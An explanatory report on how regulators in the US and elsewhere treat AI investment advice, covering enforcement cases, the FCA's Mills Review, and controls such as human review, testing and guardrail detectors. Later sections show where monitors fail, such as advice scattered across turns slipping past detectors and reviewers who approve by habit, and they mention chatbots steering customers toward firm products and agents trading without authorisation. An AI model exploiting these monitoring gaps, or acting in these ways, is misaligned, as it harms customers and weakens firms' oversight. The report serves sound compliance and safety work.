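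From July 2017, Betterment's written policy required its compliance officer to decide whether a software change called for new disclosures, but the false statement about daily scans remained uncorrected for almost two more years. The SEC found that until April 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures for communication between the engineers who changed the software and the compliance staff who checked the descriptions of it. The remedy was an annual review of disclosures by both groups and clearer guidance for engineers on when to consult a lawyer.

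Poor records made some of these cases worse. Betterment couldn't tell the SEC which clients had switched on tax-loss harvesting between March 2016 and October 2017. Four years before ChatGPT was released, the SEC enforced its record-keeping rule against Wealthfront for failing to keep some Twitter direct messages about its advice to clients.

### Models that nobody checked

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimiser, weighed them against expected returns. In 2007 two programmers linked a new version of the risk model to the optimiser. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains that some figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and that the code failed to convert them, so a 5% risk that arrived as 0.05 would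 be read as 0.05%. The error effectively removed one of the model's main controls on risk, affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios, and caused losses of $216,806,864.

The firm's simulations before launch did not reveal the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' code. An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it at once, but a senior official told the staff to keep quiet. When clients complained about their results, the firm blamed market volatility, and it told one of them that the disabled risk control was working. The firm told the SEC about the error in March 2010, on the day examiners arrived at its offices.

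The SEC charged AXA Rosenberg over its concealment of a coding error and its weak procedures, but did not treat the error itself as a violation. It also charged Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, with securities fraud (SEC, 2011). He paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The SEC describes these as the first cases to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

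Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager, had known since at least 2019 that employees could alter its trading models without permission, but it did not deal with the problem until August 2023. By then one employee had made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which made some funds perform better and others worse than they otherwise would have. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025) summarises the charges as a failure to address known vulnerabilities, deficient procedures and a breach of whistleblower protections. The SEC also charged the firm with failing to supervise the employee, which it could do because a person had made the changes. There may be no such person when a chatbot gives a bad answer.

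FINRA's June 2021 settlement with Robinhood resembles a chatbot case more closely. Options are contracts to buy or sell a security at a set price, and a customer can lose everything she puts into one. A broker must consider each customer's finances and experience before letting her trade them. Robinhood left this mostly to programs it called "option account approval bots", with limited oversight by its principals. FINRA found that the bots had approved thousands of customers who did not meet the firm's own criteria or whose accounts showed warning signs. Some were under 21 and claimed more than three years' experience with options, which they could hardly have had if they opened an account at 18.

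FINRA objected that the software accepted answers any attentive person would have questioned. It could have brought much the same case against a firm that used a spreadsheet. A chatbot has the same fault if it accepts "I can handle risk" from a customer with $6,000 in cash and doesn't follow up.

### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first two cases against investment advisers for false claims about AI. Delphia had said that its machine learning used clients' personal data, such as bank and social media records, to choose investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and couldn't support the claim. It had also advertised tax-loss harvesting that it did not offer.

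Neither case depended on a claim about AI or tested whether the firm's advice was good. The same is true of the SEC's September 2024 case against Inspire Investing, an adviser that invests according to biblical values. The SEC (2024) reported that Inspire claimed to evaluate companies with a "data-driven methodology" but relied mainly on manual research. In October 2024, Rimar Capital and its executives settled charges that they had misrepresented the use of AI to trade for clients.

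Two cases from 2025 concern companies outside finance. Presto, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, had exaggerated how well the system worked without human help. Morrison Foerster reports that Presto paid no civil penalty because of its cooperation, its financial condition and the corrections it had made. In April the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases. According to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand.

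Investment firms with chatbots may be tempted to exaggerate their human oversight instead. If a firm advertises that human experts check its model's advice, but they read only one conversation in a thousand, the SEC could bring a case without finding any bad advice.

### Why the advice itself was rarely at issue

Of the cases in the table, only Robinhood's was about whether something suited the customer, and it concerned access to a kind of trading rather than a recommendation. The Schwab case came close to being about suitability, because the firm's own figures showed that the cash would usually cost clients money, but the SEC charged Schwab over what it had told them.

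False statements are easier to prove than bad advice. To show that Wahed did not rebalance as promised, the SEC needed the firm's brochure and its trading records. To show that portfolios were wrong for customers, it would have needed to examine each customer's finances and available alternatives, and then prove what a careful adviser would have recommended to that customer.

The products probably also help explain why so few cases concerned unsuitable advice. Most robo-advisers put customers into a few diversified funds with low fees, and it is hard to call such a portfolio unsuitable for many people. A language model that can discuss any investment has more ways to give unsuitable advice, so the shortage of past cases should not reassure a firm that uses one.

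The SEC's current leadership has reinforced the pattern. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty* reports that all but one of the fiduciary cases brought under Chairman Atkins rest on the duty to disclose conflicts rather than the broader fiduciary duty that includes care. So if a brokerage or adviser's chatbot told the 61-year-old to move $240,000 into a growth fund, the SEC might look first at what the firm had said about the chatbot and what the firm earned from the move. FINRA, a state regulator or a later SEC chair could have different priorities.

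### Why settled orders are weak precedent

In every case in the table, the regulator (FINRA for Robinhood, the SEC for the rest) wrote the findings, and the firm settled without admitting or denying them. No judge tested the facts or the legal theory. A firm may settle even if it expects to win, because a trial is expensive and damages its reputation. A full defence would have cost Hedgeable much more than its $80,000 penalty.

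The SEC also states in several of its orders that the findings do not bind anyone else. If it brought a similar case against a firm with a chatbot, the firm could argue that Ally had been wrong to settle, and a court would have to consider the question afresh. The SEC is also not obliged to bring a case just because it brought a similar one under a previous chair.

Settlements are still useful evidence of what the agency's staff look for. The agency brought the Schwab and Ally cases under chairs from different political parties, and both cases concerned a cash setting that benefited the firm. The staff would therefore probably object to a similar setting in a chatbot.

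### What carries over to language models

The conflict-of-interest cases apply almost unchanged to language models. An instruction to favour the firm's own funds serves the same purpose as Ally's 30% setting, and the firm must disclose its real reason for it. The instruction may be easier to prove because someone wrote it in plain English. But if the model favours a product because of its training, there may be no written instruction to find and no decision to disclose.

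Firms that use language models can also fail to keep their descriptions up to date, as Betterment did, and the failure is harder for them to avoid. Betterment's engineers knew that they had changed the scanning frequency, but a firm that rents its model may not know that the supplier has changed anything. Its compliance staff therefore need to hear from the supplier as well as from their own engineers.

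Checking a description against the software is where the comparison breaks down. An examiner could read Wealthfront's code and establish that it did not monitor every account for wash sales. A language model has no code that says when it will recommend a leveraged fund, so the firm can only put questions to it and count the results. If *n* independent tests produce no such recommendation, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is

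$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A firm that promises its chatbot will "never" recommend a leveraged fund cannot verify that promise by testing, and one saved conversation can disprove it. After 1,000 tests without such a recommendation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. At 50,000 conversations a day, that would mean 150 such recommendations daily, even assuming that the test questions resemble what customers ask. It would be safer to have ordinary software block the names of such funds, and to promise only that.

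Compensation would also be harder to calculate for a chatbot's advice. The loss at AXA Rosenberg could be calculated exactly because a fixed model can be rerun without the error. Suppose a faulty instruction raises the share of customers whom a chatbot steers into a growth fund from 5% to 20%. Out of 1,000 customers, 200 get the recommendation, but about 50 would have got it anyway, and nobody can tell which 50. If the fund was unsuitable for all 200, the firm should compensate them all. If it suited some of them, a regulator would have to examine each customer's circumstances, which regulators mostly avoided in earlier cases.

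Regulators have not yet brought a language-model case, but that is weak evidence that they are content. The Wealthfront, Wahed, Schwab and Betterment orders came between two and a half and four years after the conduct had ended. On that timetable, a case over chatbot advice given in the autumn of 2026 might not appear until 2029 or 2030. It might also resemble older brokerage cases more than robo-adviser cases. McGuireWoods lists excessive trading and unauthorised trading among the SEC enforcement staff's priorities for broker-dealers, and an AI agent with access to a customer's account could do either.

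## What do regulators outside the United States ask for?

Much like the SEC and FINRA, regulators in Hong Kong, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore, Australia and Canada start from the position that existing duties apply and that the firm is answerable for what its model tells customers. They differ most on human review. Hong Kong's regulator expects a person to check a model's investment advice before the client sees it, which US rules don't generally require. British rules put more weight on how customers fare and on which manager is personally accountable.

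### Hong Kong's check before the client sees the answer

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses brokers and advisers in Hong Kong. Its circular on generative AI language models took effect on November 12, 2024, the day it was issued, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The circular also covers products that firms buy from other companies. Freshfields explains that senior management must stay closely involved throughout a system's life and put qualified people in charge of building or buying the model.

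The SFC treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses, because a wrong answer could lead a firm to recommend an unsuitable product. It expects extra safeguards for them:

- **Validation:** the firm should validate the model before launch and keep monitoring it, so that its answers are accurate enough for the particular use.
- **Human review:** a person should check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user.
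- **Consistency testing:** the firm should test whether the answer stays the same when someone words the same question slightly differently.
- **Disclosure:** the firm should tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong.

Human review makes instant advice from a chatbot almost impossible, because clients have to wait while someone reads each answer. A firm that uses a language model to draft advice for human advisers already has people who can review the drafts.

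A check for factual accuracy can also miss unsuitable advice. The reviewer should notice if the chatbot gives a fund's fee as 0.5% when it is 1.5%. But she could approve an answer recommending a growth fund to the 61-year-old, since everything it said about the fund might be true. The SFC's code of conduct separately requires suitable advice, so a sensible firm would have her check both accuracy and suitability.

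Consistency testing has a similar limit, because a model that ignores a client's debts however she words her question is still consistent. GPT-4o might pass easily, even though its allocations to shares depended almost entirely on the client's stated risk tolerance.

The circular is guidance, not legislation, but a firm that disregards it risks its standing with its licensing regulator. In *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024), Debevoise expected the circular to influence regulators elsewhere. Two years later, it is still unusual for regulators to ask firms to review a model's output before sending it, and the SFC does not appear to have relaxed or replaced the circular.

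### Britain's Consumer Duty and its senior managers

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates investment advice. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid foreseeable harm, communicate in a way that supports informed decisions, offer fair value, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. Firms that give personal advice must also follow suitability rules much like the EU's.

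The UK's Consumer Duty applies whether or not an answer is a recommendation, so a British firm has less to gain than a US broker-dealer from arguing that its chatbot only educates. The Duty also requires firms to monitor customer outcomes. Suppose that after reading a chatbot's explanation of pension withdrawals, 8% of customers under 50 misunderstand the tax, compared with 30% of those over 70. The firm would have to find out why and improve the explanation, even if every sentence was accurate.

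Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager is personally accountable for a defined part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in that part, the FCA can sanction the manager for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The FCA doesn't have to show that an employee did anything wrong. The SEC, by contrast, would have difficulty when a chatbot gave the advice, because the US failure-to-supervise provisions require "another person" to have committed the violation.

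The regime doesn't make a manager liable for every mistake, and it is uncertain which steps count as reasonable when a supplier can change the model. A manager who had the new version tested before launch would have a much better defence than one who never knew the model had changed.

### Guidance, targeted support and advice

British law distinguishes three kinds of help with investments. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without recommending anything to the individual. Targeted support, a new category, lets an authorised firm make a suggestion designed for a group of people who share characteristics. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on the customer's own circumstances.

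Suppose a British saver of 61 asks her pension provider's chatbot what to do. If the chatbot explains how growth funds work, it is giving guidance. The firm is providing targeted support if it defines a group of customers, such as those within five years of retirement who hold mostly shares, and suggests that all of them consider a lower-risk fund. If the chatbot recommends a fund based on her spending, her debts and her husband's pension, it is giving advice, and the firm must meet the full suitability standard.

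A language model will use whatever the customer tells it unless the firm prevents this. That is the model's main strength, but it creates a legal problem for a firm that wants to offer only targeted support. A mixed design like Origin's is probably safest here too, where fixed rules determine which group the customer belongs to and which approved suggestion she sees.

### What the Mills Review found

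The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He received 140 written submissions and commissioned consumer research, then published his findings in July in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026).

He found considerable demand for help with money. Only 9% of British consumers receive traditional financial advice in a year, while about 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to advise them. One in five adults was open to AI that acts on its own within preset instructions.

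Among people who use AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information. Mills classed 19% of consumers as confident and uncritical, and says they underestimate the risks. He classed another 7% as unconfident but still relatively trusting, and considers them vulnerable to over-reliance. Debt advisers told the review about clients who had first received wrong information from a general-purpose chatbot and then had to be redirected to a safer course.

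Mills describes five roles for the human as AI takes on more work:

| Role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Explains what a growth fund is |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Helps her draw up a retirement budget |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Tells her to move her savings |
| Approver | Prepares an action for her to authorise | Fills in the transfer and asks her to confirm |
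| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Moves her money between funds while she monitors |

These are new examples of the roles he describes. He thinks the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime work well for the first three roles, but come under serious strain once AI prepares or takes actions itself. A customer may not understand the thousands of small decisions AI makes for her, and consent she gave once may not be enough.

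The line between advice and guidance comes under pressure earlier. Mills finds that general-purpose models can already produce personalised recommendations that resemble regulated advice while remaining outside the FCA's remit. Regulated firms complain that they may not offer similar help without meeting the full requirements. Mills concludes that the framework "remains fit for purpose", but he finds this line to be its weakest part, and it is the part that matters most to someone asking ChatGPT about her pension.

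Mills advises against rushing to write AI-specific rules and prefers guidance on how existing duties apply. He reports that respondents wanted clarity rather than a new system. Their agreement with him is not strong evidence that the present rules are enough, because he helped build the Consumer Duty and many of the respondents were firms that would have to pay for new rules.

His first recommendation is a review, within three to six months, of how consumers use general-purpose models for financial decisions and whether the FCA's remit still covers the right activities. He suggests asking the government, in the longer term, for stronger powers over activities and companies outside that remit. He also recommends clarifying what senior managers must do, and what evidence of good outcomes firms need, as AI becomes more autonomous. The other five recommendations cover coordination between authorities,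 the FCA's AI testing lab, standards for AI agents, the FCA's own use of AI in supervision, and a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

### The FCA's response

On October 19, 2026, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). She called on providers of general-purpose AI to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice.

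An FCA survey shows why she is concerned. It covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. (*FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives the figure for young investors as 40%.) People who believe this may expect help or compensation that isn't available.

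The call for disclaimers is a request with no deadline, and the FCA says general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit. A notice beside each answer would be harder to miss than the disclaimer on OpenAI's help page, but it might not change what people do, because disclosure made no detectable difference in Greubel and colleagues' experiment.

The FCA also says that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. An AI company would therefore take more legal risk by launching a dedicated investment adviser in Britain than by letting its general assistant answer the same questions.

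The FCA published examples of good and poor practice for regulated firms on the same day. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance, and operational resilience, and add no new requirements. Rusu's examples of poor practice included tools with no defined need, tools that exclude vulnerable customers, and exaggerated claims about what a tool can do. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that a parliamentary committee had asked for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence.

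A few days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate changes to legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills's longer-term proposals for new powers would need the government's support, so they look unlikely to progress quickly.

In late November the FCA set expectations for AI agents. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies must assess whether their products need authorisation, and may have to do so again when they add functions. An app that only displays a customer's pension could need authorisation once it starts arranging transfers. Regulated firms must establish how customers authorise transactions and whether those customers understand how much authority they have given the agent.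 The FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways to grant that authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits in advance.

### The European Union

The main EU law on investment advice, MiFID II, requires a firm to obtain information about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. A firm that doesn't obtain the necessary information must not recommend anything to that client. In the United States, SEC staff say only that a firm should generally decline to make a recommendation in that situation.

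A regulation under MiFID II makes the firm responsible for the suitability assessment and states that using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. Tools for assessing clients must be fit for purpose, and the firm must take reasonable steps to check that a client's answers are consistent. A European firm whose chatbot accepts "I can handle risk" from someone with almost no cash would therefore risk breaching a binding rule as well as guidance.

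Two other requirements would be useful checks on a language model. If the firm recommends switching investments, it must analyse the costs and benefits and be able to show that the benefits are greater. It must also give retail clients a written statement explaining how the advice suits them. If the model writes that statement, the firm needs other evidence of how the model reached the recommendation.

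The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a statement on AI in retail investment services on May 30, 2024. The statement covers tools such as ChatGPT that staff use with or without their managers' knowledge. ESMA warned about false answers, biased data, opaque decisions and excessive reliance on AI. It expects a firm's management to understand how the firm uses AI, and the firm to test and monitor its AI rigorously. It also asks for records of data sources, algorithms and later changes, and is more explicit about this than the US record-keeping rules. The statement explains how ESMA interprets existing law, and it creates no separate obligations.

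The EU's AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not giving investment advice. A chatbot that recommends funds is therefore not subject to the Act's strictest requirements unless it also performs a listed task. Since August 2026, it has still had to make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, which could apply to a chatbot designed to pressure customers into buying costly products.

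The EU has imposed more detailed duties on a bank that uses AI to score loan applications than on one whose chatbot gives investment advice. Much of the difference exists because MiFID II already requires investment advice to be suitable for the customer. But MiFID II has no equivalent of Hong Kong's expectation that a person check the advice before the customer receives it.

### Singapore, Australia and Canada

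Singapore's Financial Advisers Act requires advisers to have a reasonable basis for their recommendations, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues guidelines on how to meet that requirement. Its 2018 guidelines for digital advisers make the board and senior management responsible for the algorithms. They call for testing, control over changes, and a way to suspend advice when the firm finds an error. In November 2025, MAS proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that would cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate each one on its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and match human oversight and testing to the rating. An advice chatbot would probably rate highly on all three.

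Australian law is clearer than US law about who is responsible when a computer program gives personal advice to retail clients. The company offering the advice is treated as the provider, so it must act in the client's best interests even if no human adviser took part. In its 2016 guidance on digital advice, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) says it expects firms to have someone who understands the algorithms, to test them, and to review the advice regularly. In October 2024, ASIC reported on how 23 financial firms governed their AI. Nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even fewer had policies on disclosing the use of AI. ASIC found that governance lagged behind the use of AI in general, across banks, insurers and lenders as well as advisers. It did not measure how often chatbots gave poor advice.

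In Canada, provincial regulators coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). Registered firms must make sure that a recommendation suits the client and puts the client's interest first. In December 2024, the CSA's staff published guidance on AI that doubted current systems could reliably replace a registered individual in deciding what is suitable. The staff were particularly concerned that a model's decisions are hard to explain. Their position is closer to Hong Kong's than to FINRA's, though they did not prescribe a check of every answer. Models have improved greatly since then, but their decisions are not necessarily easier to explain.

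### The six regimes side by side

In the table, bold type marks binding requirements. Everything else is guidance, a proposal or the absence of a specific rule.

| | Human review | Testing | Records | Disclosure | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | A person checks advice for accuracy before the client sees it | Validation, monitoring and reworded questions | **Business records, generally for seven years** | Tell clients that it is AI and may be wrong | **Approved responsible officers**; senior management oversees the model |
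| United Kingdom | No rule for each answer | **Monitor customers' outcomes** | **Suitability records, generally for at least five years** | **Communications that support informed decisions**; disclaimers requested from AI providers | **Individual senior managers** |
| European Union | No rule for each answer | **Assessment tools fit for purpose**; ESMA expects rigorous testing | **Suitability records**; ESMA also expects records of data, algorithms and changes | **Tell people that it is AI, unless obvious; written suitability statement** | **The firm's management body** |
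| Singapore | Oversight matched to risk (proposed in 2025) | Test algorithms and control changes | **Client information and the basis of advice** | Explain the algorithm's assumptions and limits | Board and senior management |
| Australia | Regular review of the advice produced | Test algorithms before launch and after changes | **Advice records for seven years** | **Written statement of the advice and its basis** | **The company offering the advice**; someone who understands the algorithms |
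| Canada | Staff doubt that AI can replace a registered person on suitability | Test before and during use | **Records showing compliance, for seven years** | Describe the use of AI clearly and without exaggeration | **A designated senior executive and a chief compliance officer** |

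## Which controls can be shown to work?

The easiest controls for a firm to verify are fixed limits that ordinary software enforces, such as a list of permitted funds or a cap on trade size. A guardrail model is a second model that checks questions or answers and blocks or flags those that break a rule. Guardrail models and human reviewers both miss some bad answers, so a firm has to measure how many. The evidence that a control works is weakest for warning notices.

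Regulators have named most of these controls, but usually as suggestions, and they rarely say how well a control has to perform.

| Control | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | FINRA suggests regular human checks of a model's output | Hong Kong expects a check before the client sees advice |
| Testing before launch | FINRA suggests "robust testing" | Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia expect it |
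| Fixed engine that chooses the product | Guidance for robo-advisers covers the engine, but doesn't ask firms to use one | Much the same in Singapore and Australia |
| Guardrail model | FINRA accepts AI tools in supervision if firms vet, test and monitor them | No specific request |
| Sampling past conversations | FINRA allows risk-based review and suggests monitoring questions and answers | The UK requires firms to monitor customers' outcomes |
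| Disclosure | Firms must disclose costs and conflicts | Hong Kong and the EU also expect firms to tell customers that they are dealing with AI |
| Shutdown | FINRA suggests clear authority to shut down AI agents | Singapore expects a way to suspend faulty advice |

The examples below use an invented brokerage whose chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a day. In 1% of them, or 500, it gives an answer that breaks a rule.

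### Human review

In full review, a person reads each of the model's answers and corrects or rejects any that are wrong. At three minutes per conversation, the hypothetical brokerage would need 2,500 hours of reading a day, or more than 300 full-time reviewers. Full review is realistic for a model that drafts letters for human advisers, but hardly realistic for a chatbot.

Reviewers can accept many wrong answers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was right 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%.

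Checking financial advice differs from reading a scan because a reviewer can look up facts such as a fund's fee. But human approval doesn't catch every fault at brokerages either. FINRA's staff found faults in 10% of the retail communications that firms filed between 2023 and 2025, even though a principal was supposed to have approved each one.

Guidance from LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI testing, suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the model and how quickly they respond, because a low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. But the override rate alone is hard to interpret. A reviewer who rejects one draft in 200 may be catching every serious mistake if the model makes only one in that many drafts, but she is missing nine if it makes ten. The firm can measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting faulty drafts among the real ones, as in the Rule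 3120 test described earlier.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's December 2025 oversight report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, adapted quality testing, or both. On that reading, a brokerage could rely mainly on testing to supervise its chatbot if the tests were good enough.

### Testing before launch

The firm asks the model a set of questions and judges the answers before any customer can use the model. This can reveal faults that a reviewer would never see in a single answer. The studies by Bakshi and colleagues and by Ross and Lo revealed such faults using invented client profiles, and a brokerage could run the same kinds of tests on its own chatbot.

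The areas that FINRA suggests testing include accuracy but not suitability, which a firm should add.

The main limitation is sample size. A few hundred test questions will reveal that a model often fails to ask about debts, but not a modest increase in a rare fault. Suppose a supplier's update raises the share of unsuitable answers from 1% to 2%, which at the invented brokerage would mean 500 more customers a day getting unsuitable answers. On 300 test questions, the firm would expect about three unsuitable answers from the old version and six from the new one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need roughly 2,300 answers from each version.

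Test questions written by compliance staff also tend to be complete sentences with all the relevant facts, while a customer may type "401k move now??" and mention her husband's illness ten minutes later. Real conversations, with names and account numbers removed, make better tests. Even realistic tests can miss a fault nobody thought of, as AXA Rosenberg's simulations did.

### A fixed engine that chooses the product

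In this design, the language model interviews the customer and explains the result, but fixed rules choose the product. The main evidence for this design is that a firm can test the rules completely, which is impossible for a chat because no firm can list everything a customer might type. At 1,000 combinations a second, a computer can check all 9.8 million possible sets of answers to the questionnaire described earlier in under three hours, and list every set that puts a customer with no savings into a risky portfolio.

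A complete test shows only that the engine follows its rules. If those rules average a customer's contradictory answers about risk, which is poor practice, the engine will still pass. Coding errors can also last a long time in software with fixed rules when nobody runs the right test, as one did for nearly three years at Betterment.

The language model can still spoil the result at two points. It may pass the engine the wrong facts, for instance by recording that the 61-year-old needs her money in 20 years because she said she hoped to live to 81. It may also explain the engine's choice badly, for instance by adding that many people in her position prefer growth when the engine has chosen a short-term bond fund.

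The firm can reduce the first risk by showing the customer the recorded facts and asking her to confirm them before the engine runs. To reduce the second, it can use ordinary software to compare every fund name and fee in the explanation with the engine's output, and hold back the answer if they differ. This check would catch a wrong fee, but not a sentence that nudges her towards a different kind of fund.

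### Guardrail models

A guardrail model can check each answer before the customer sees it. Suppose one detects 95% of the conversations that break a rule and wrongly flags 2% of the others, both invented figures. At the invented brokerage it would catch 475 of the 500 bad conversations and miss 25. It would also flag 990 of the 49,500 harmless ones. If *s* is the share of violations it detects, *f* the share of harmless conversations it flags and *r* the share of all conversations that break a rule, the proportion of flags that are right is

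$$\frac{sr}{sr + f(1-r)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.32$$

About two flags in three are therefore false alarms. That may be acceptable, because reading the 1,465 flagged conversations takes 73 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for reading every conversation. But reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may start to approve flagged answers without much thought. If they wrongly clear 30% of the real violations, the brokerage stops about 330 of the 500 bad answers instead of 475.

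Adding a second guardrail model helps only if it catches cases the first one misses. If it caught 95% of the 25 cases the first one missed, about one would remain, but all 25 could remain if the two models tend to miss the same kinds of cases.

#### How well a specialised detector performs

*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model for Chinese financial rules. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, used a large language model to extract descriptions of prohibited behaviour from 3,120 regulatory documents, and sorted them into 35 types with the help of three financial experts. The same model wrote customers' questions, and a range of models answered them. Some of the questions and answers broke the rules. The training data also included harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, such as how to spot faked accounts rather than how to fake them.

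The researchers trained a fairly small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, on 495,590 examples. The model then practised by writing its own questions and classifying them, and it earned the highest reward for questions it classified correctly about half the time.

Three experts labelled 1,020 question-and-answer pairs for the final test. The task is hard even for specialists, since the three agreed at first on 86.9% of the pairs and dropped another 30 because they could not settle their disagreements.

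Dou and colleagues scored each detector by its F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are right) with recall *R* (the share of violations that it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect detector scores 100 when F1 is expressed as a percentage.

| Detector | F1 on questions | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger general model | 78.7 | 64.1 |
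| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, a general guardrail model, on its strict setting | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B before the special training | 16.7 | 22.9 |

A brokerage shouldn't assume that a general safety filter, or a leading model with a short instruction to look for violations, will detect them well. GPT-5.1 has since had several successors, which may score higher. The firm should also check answers as well as questions. In 2.9% of the test pairs, a harmless question got an answer that broke a rule, and these pairs account for about 9% of all rule-breaking answers.

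A firm cannot tell from these scores how many false alarms it would get. About 31% of the answers in the test broke a rule, far more than a brokerage should expect from its chatbot. If FinGuard's precision and recall on answers were both 85.4%, it would have wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the harmless answers. At the invented brokerage, where only 1% of conversations break a rule, a detector with the same recall and false alarm rate would catch 427 of the 500 that do and wrongly flag more than 3,200 others, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. FinGuard's actual precision and recall may not be equal, so a firm would have to measure both on its own conversations.

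FinGuard also adapted well to new rules. Dou and colleagues trained it on ten policy documents from sources it had not seen, without human-labelled examples, and tested it on 100 questions written by experts. Its F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6. All 100 questions broke a rule, so these scores mean it caught 52 before the training and 88 after. The test could not measure false alarms because it contained no harmless questions.

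How far the results apply to a US brokerage is uncertain. The rules and conversations were Chinese, and the violations ranged from money laundering to lending fraud. None of the 11 main categories is devoted to unsuitable investment advice. A request for help with money laundering is often recognisable from the text, but advice to buy a growth fund may break a rule only because the customer has a debt that nobody asked about.

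#### Advice that builds up over several turns

In *Between the Lines*, Li and colleagues tested whether models could recognise investment advice in whole conversations. They used GPT-4o to write most of the conversations, with five or ten turns each, and varied the customer's knowledge, the type of investment and how cautious the assistant was. They made about a sixth of the conversations tricky. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, decided which conversations contained advice.

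The table gives the share of conversations containing advice that the detector recognised, with escalating advice and advice scattered across harmless-looking messages shown separately.

| What the detector received | Escalating, short | Escalating, long | Scattered, short | Scattered, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Instructions and six random examples | 95% | 90% | 63% | 75% |
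| Instructions and the six most similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

With instructions alone, the detector missed more than half of the long conversations with scattered advice. Adding six similar examples, which any firm could easily try, doubled the share it caught, but it still missed about one in six of these conversations.

The detector was also often confident when it was wrong about scattered advice. A firm that sends only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of these errors.

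Li and colleagues did not report false alarms. A detector that flagged every conversation would score 100% in each column, so the table alone can't show which setup would be most useful to a brokerage. The labels are questionable too. In the paper's example of scattered advice, the assistant gives five general answers about high-yield bonds, including their risks and how to diversify, but names no product and knows nothing about the customer. A US lawyer could reasonably call that education, in which case the detector would be right not to flag it. Li and colleagues say that their categories are not a legal definition of advice.

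To catch advice that builds up over several turns, a guardrail model has to reread the whole conversation before each new answer goes out. In a ten-turn conversation, it would process 55 turns in total instead of ten. That makes each check slower and more expensive, though still far cheaper than human review.

### Sampling past conversations

Reviewers can read a random sample of finished conversations. This is the best way to estimate how often the chatbot gives bad answers to real customers, but it comes too late to protect the customers in the sample. If the 61-year-old starts a transfer on Wednesday and a reviewer reads her conversation on Friday, her money may already have left the plan.

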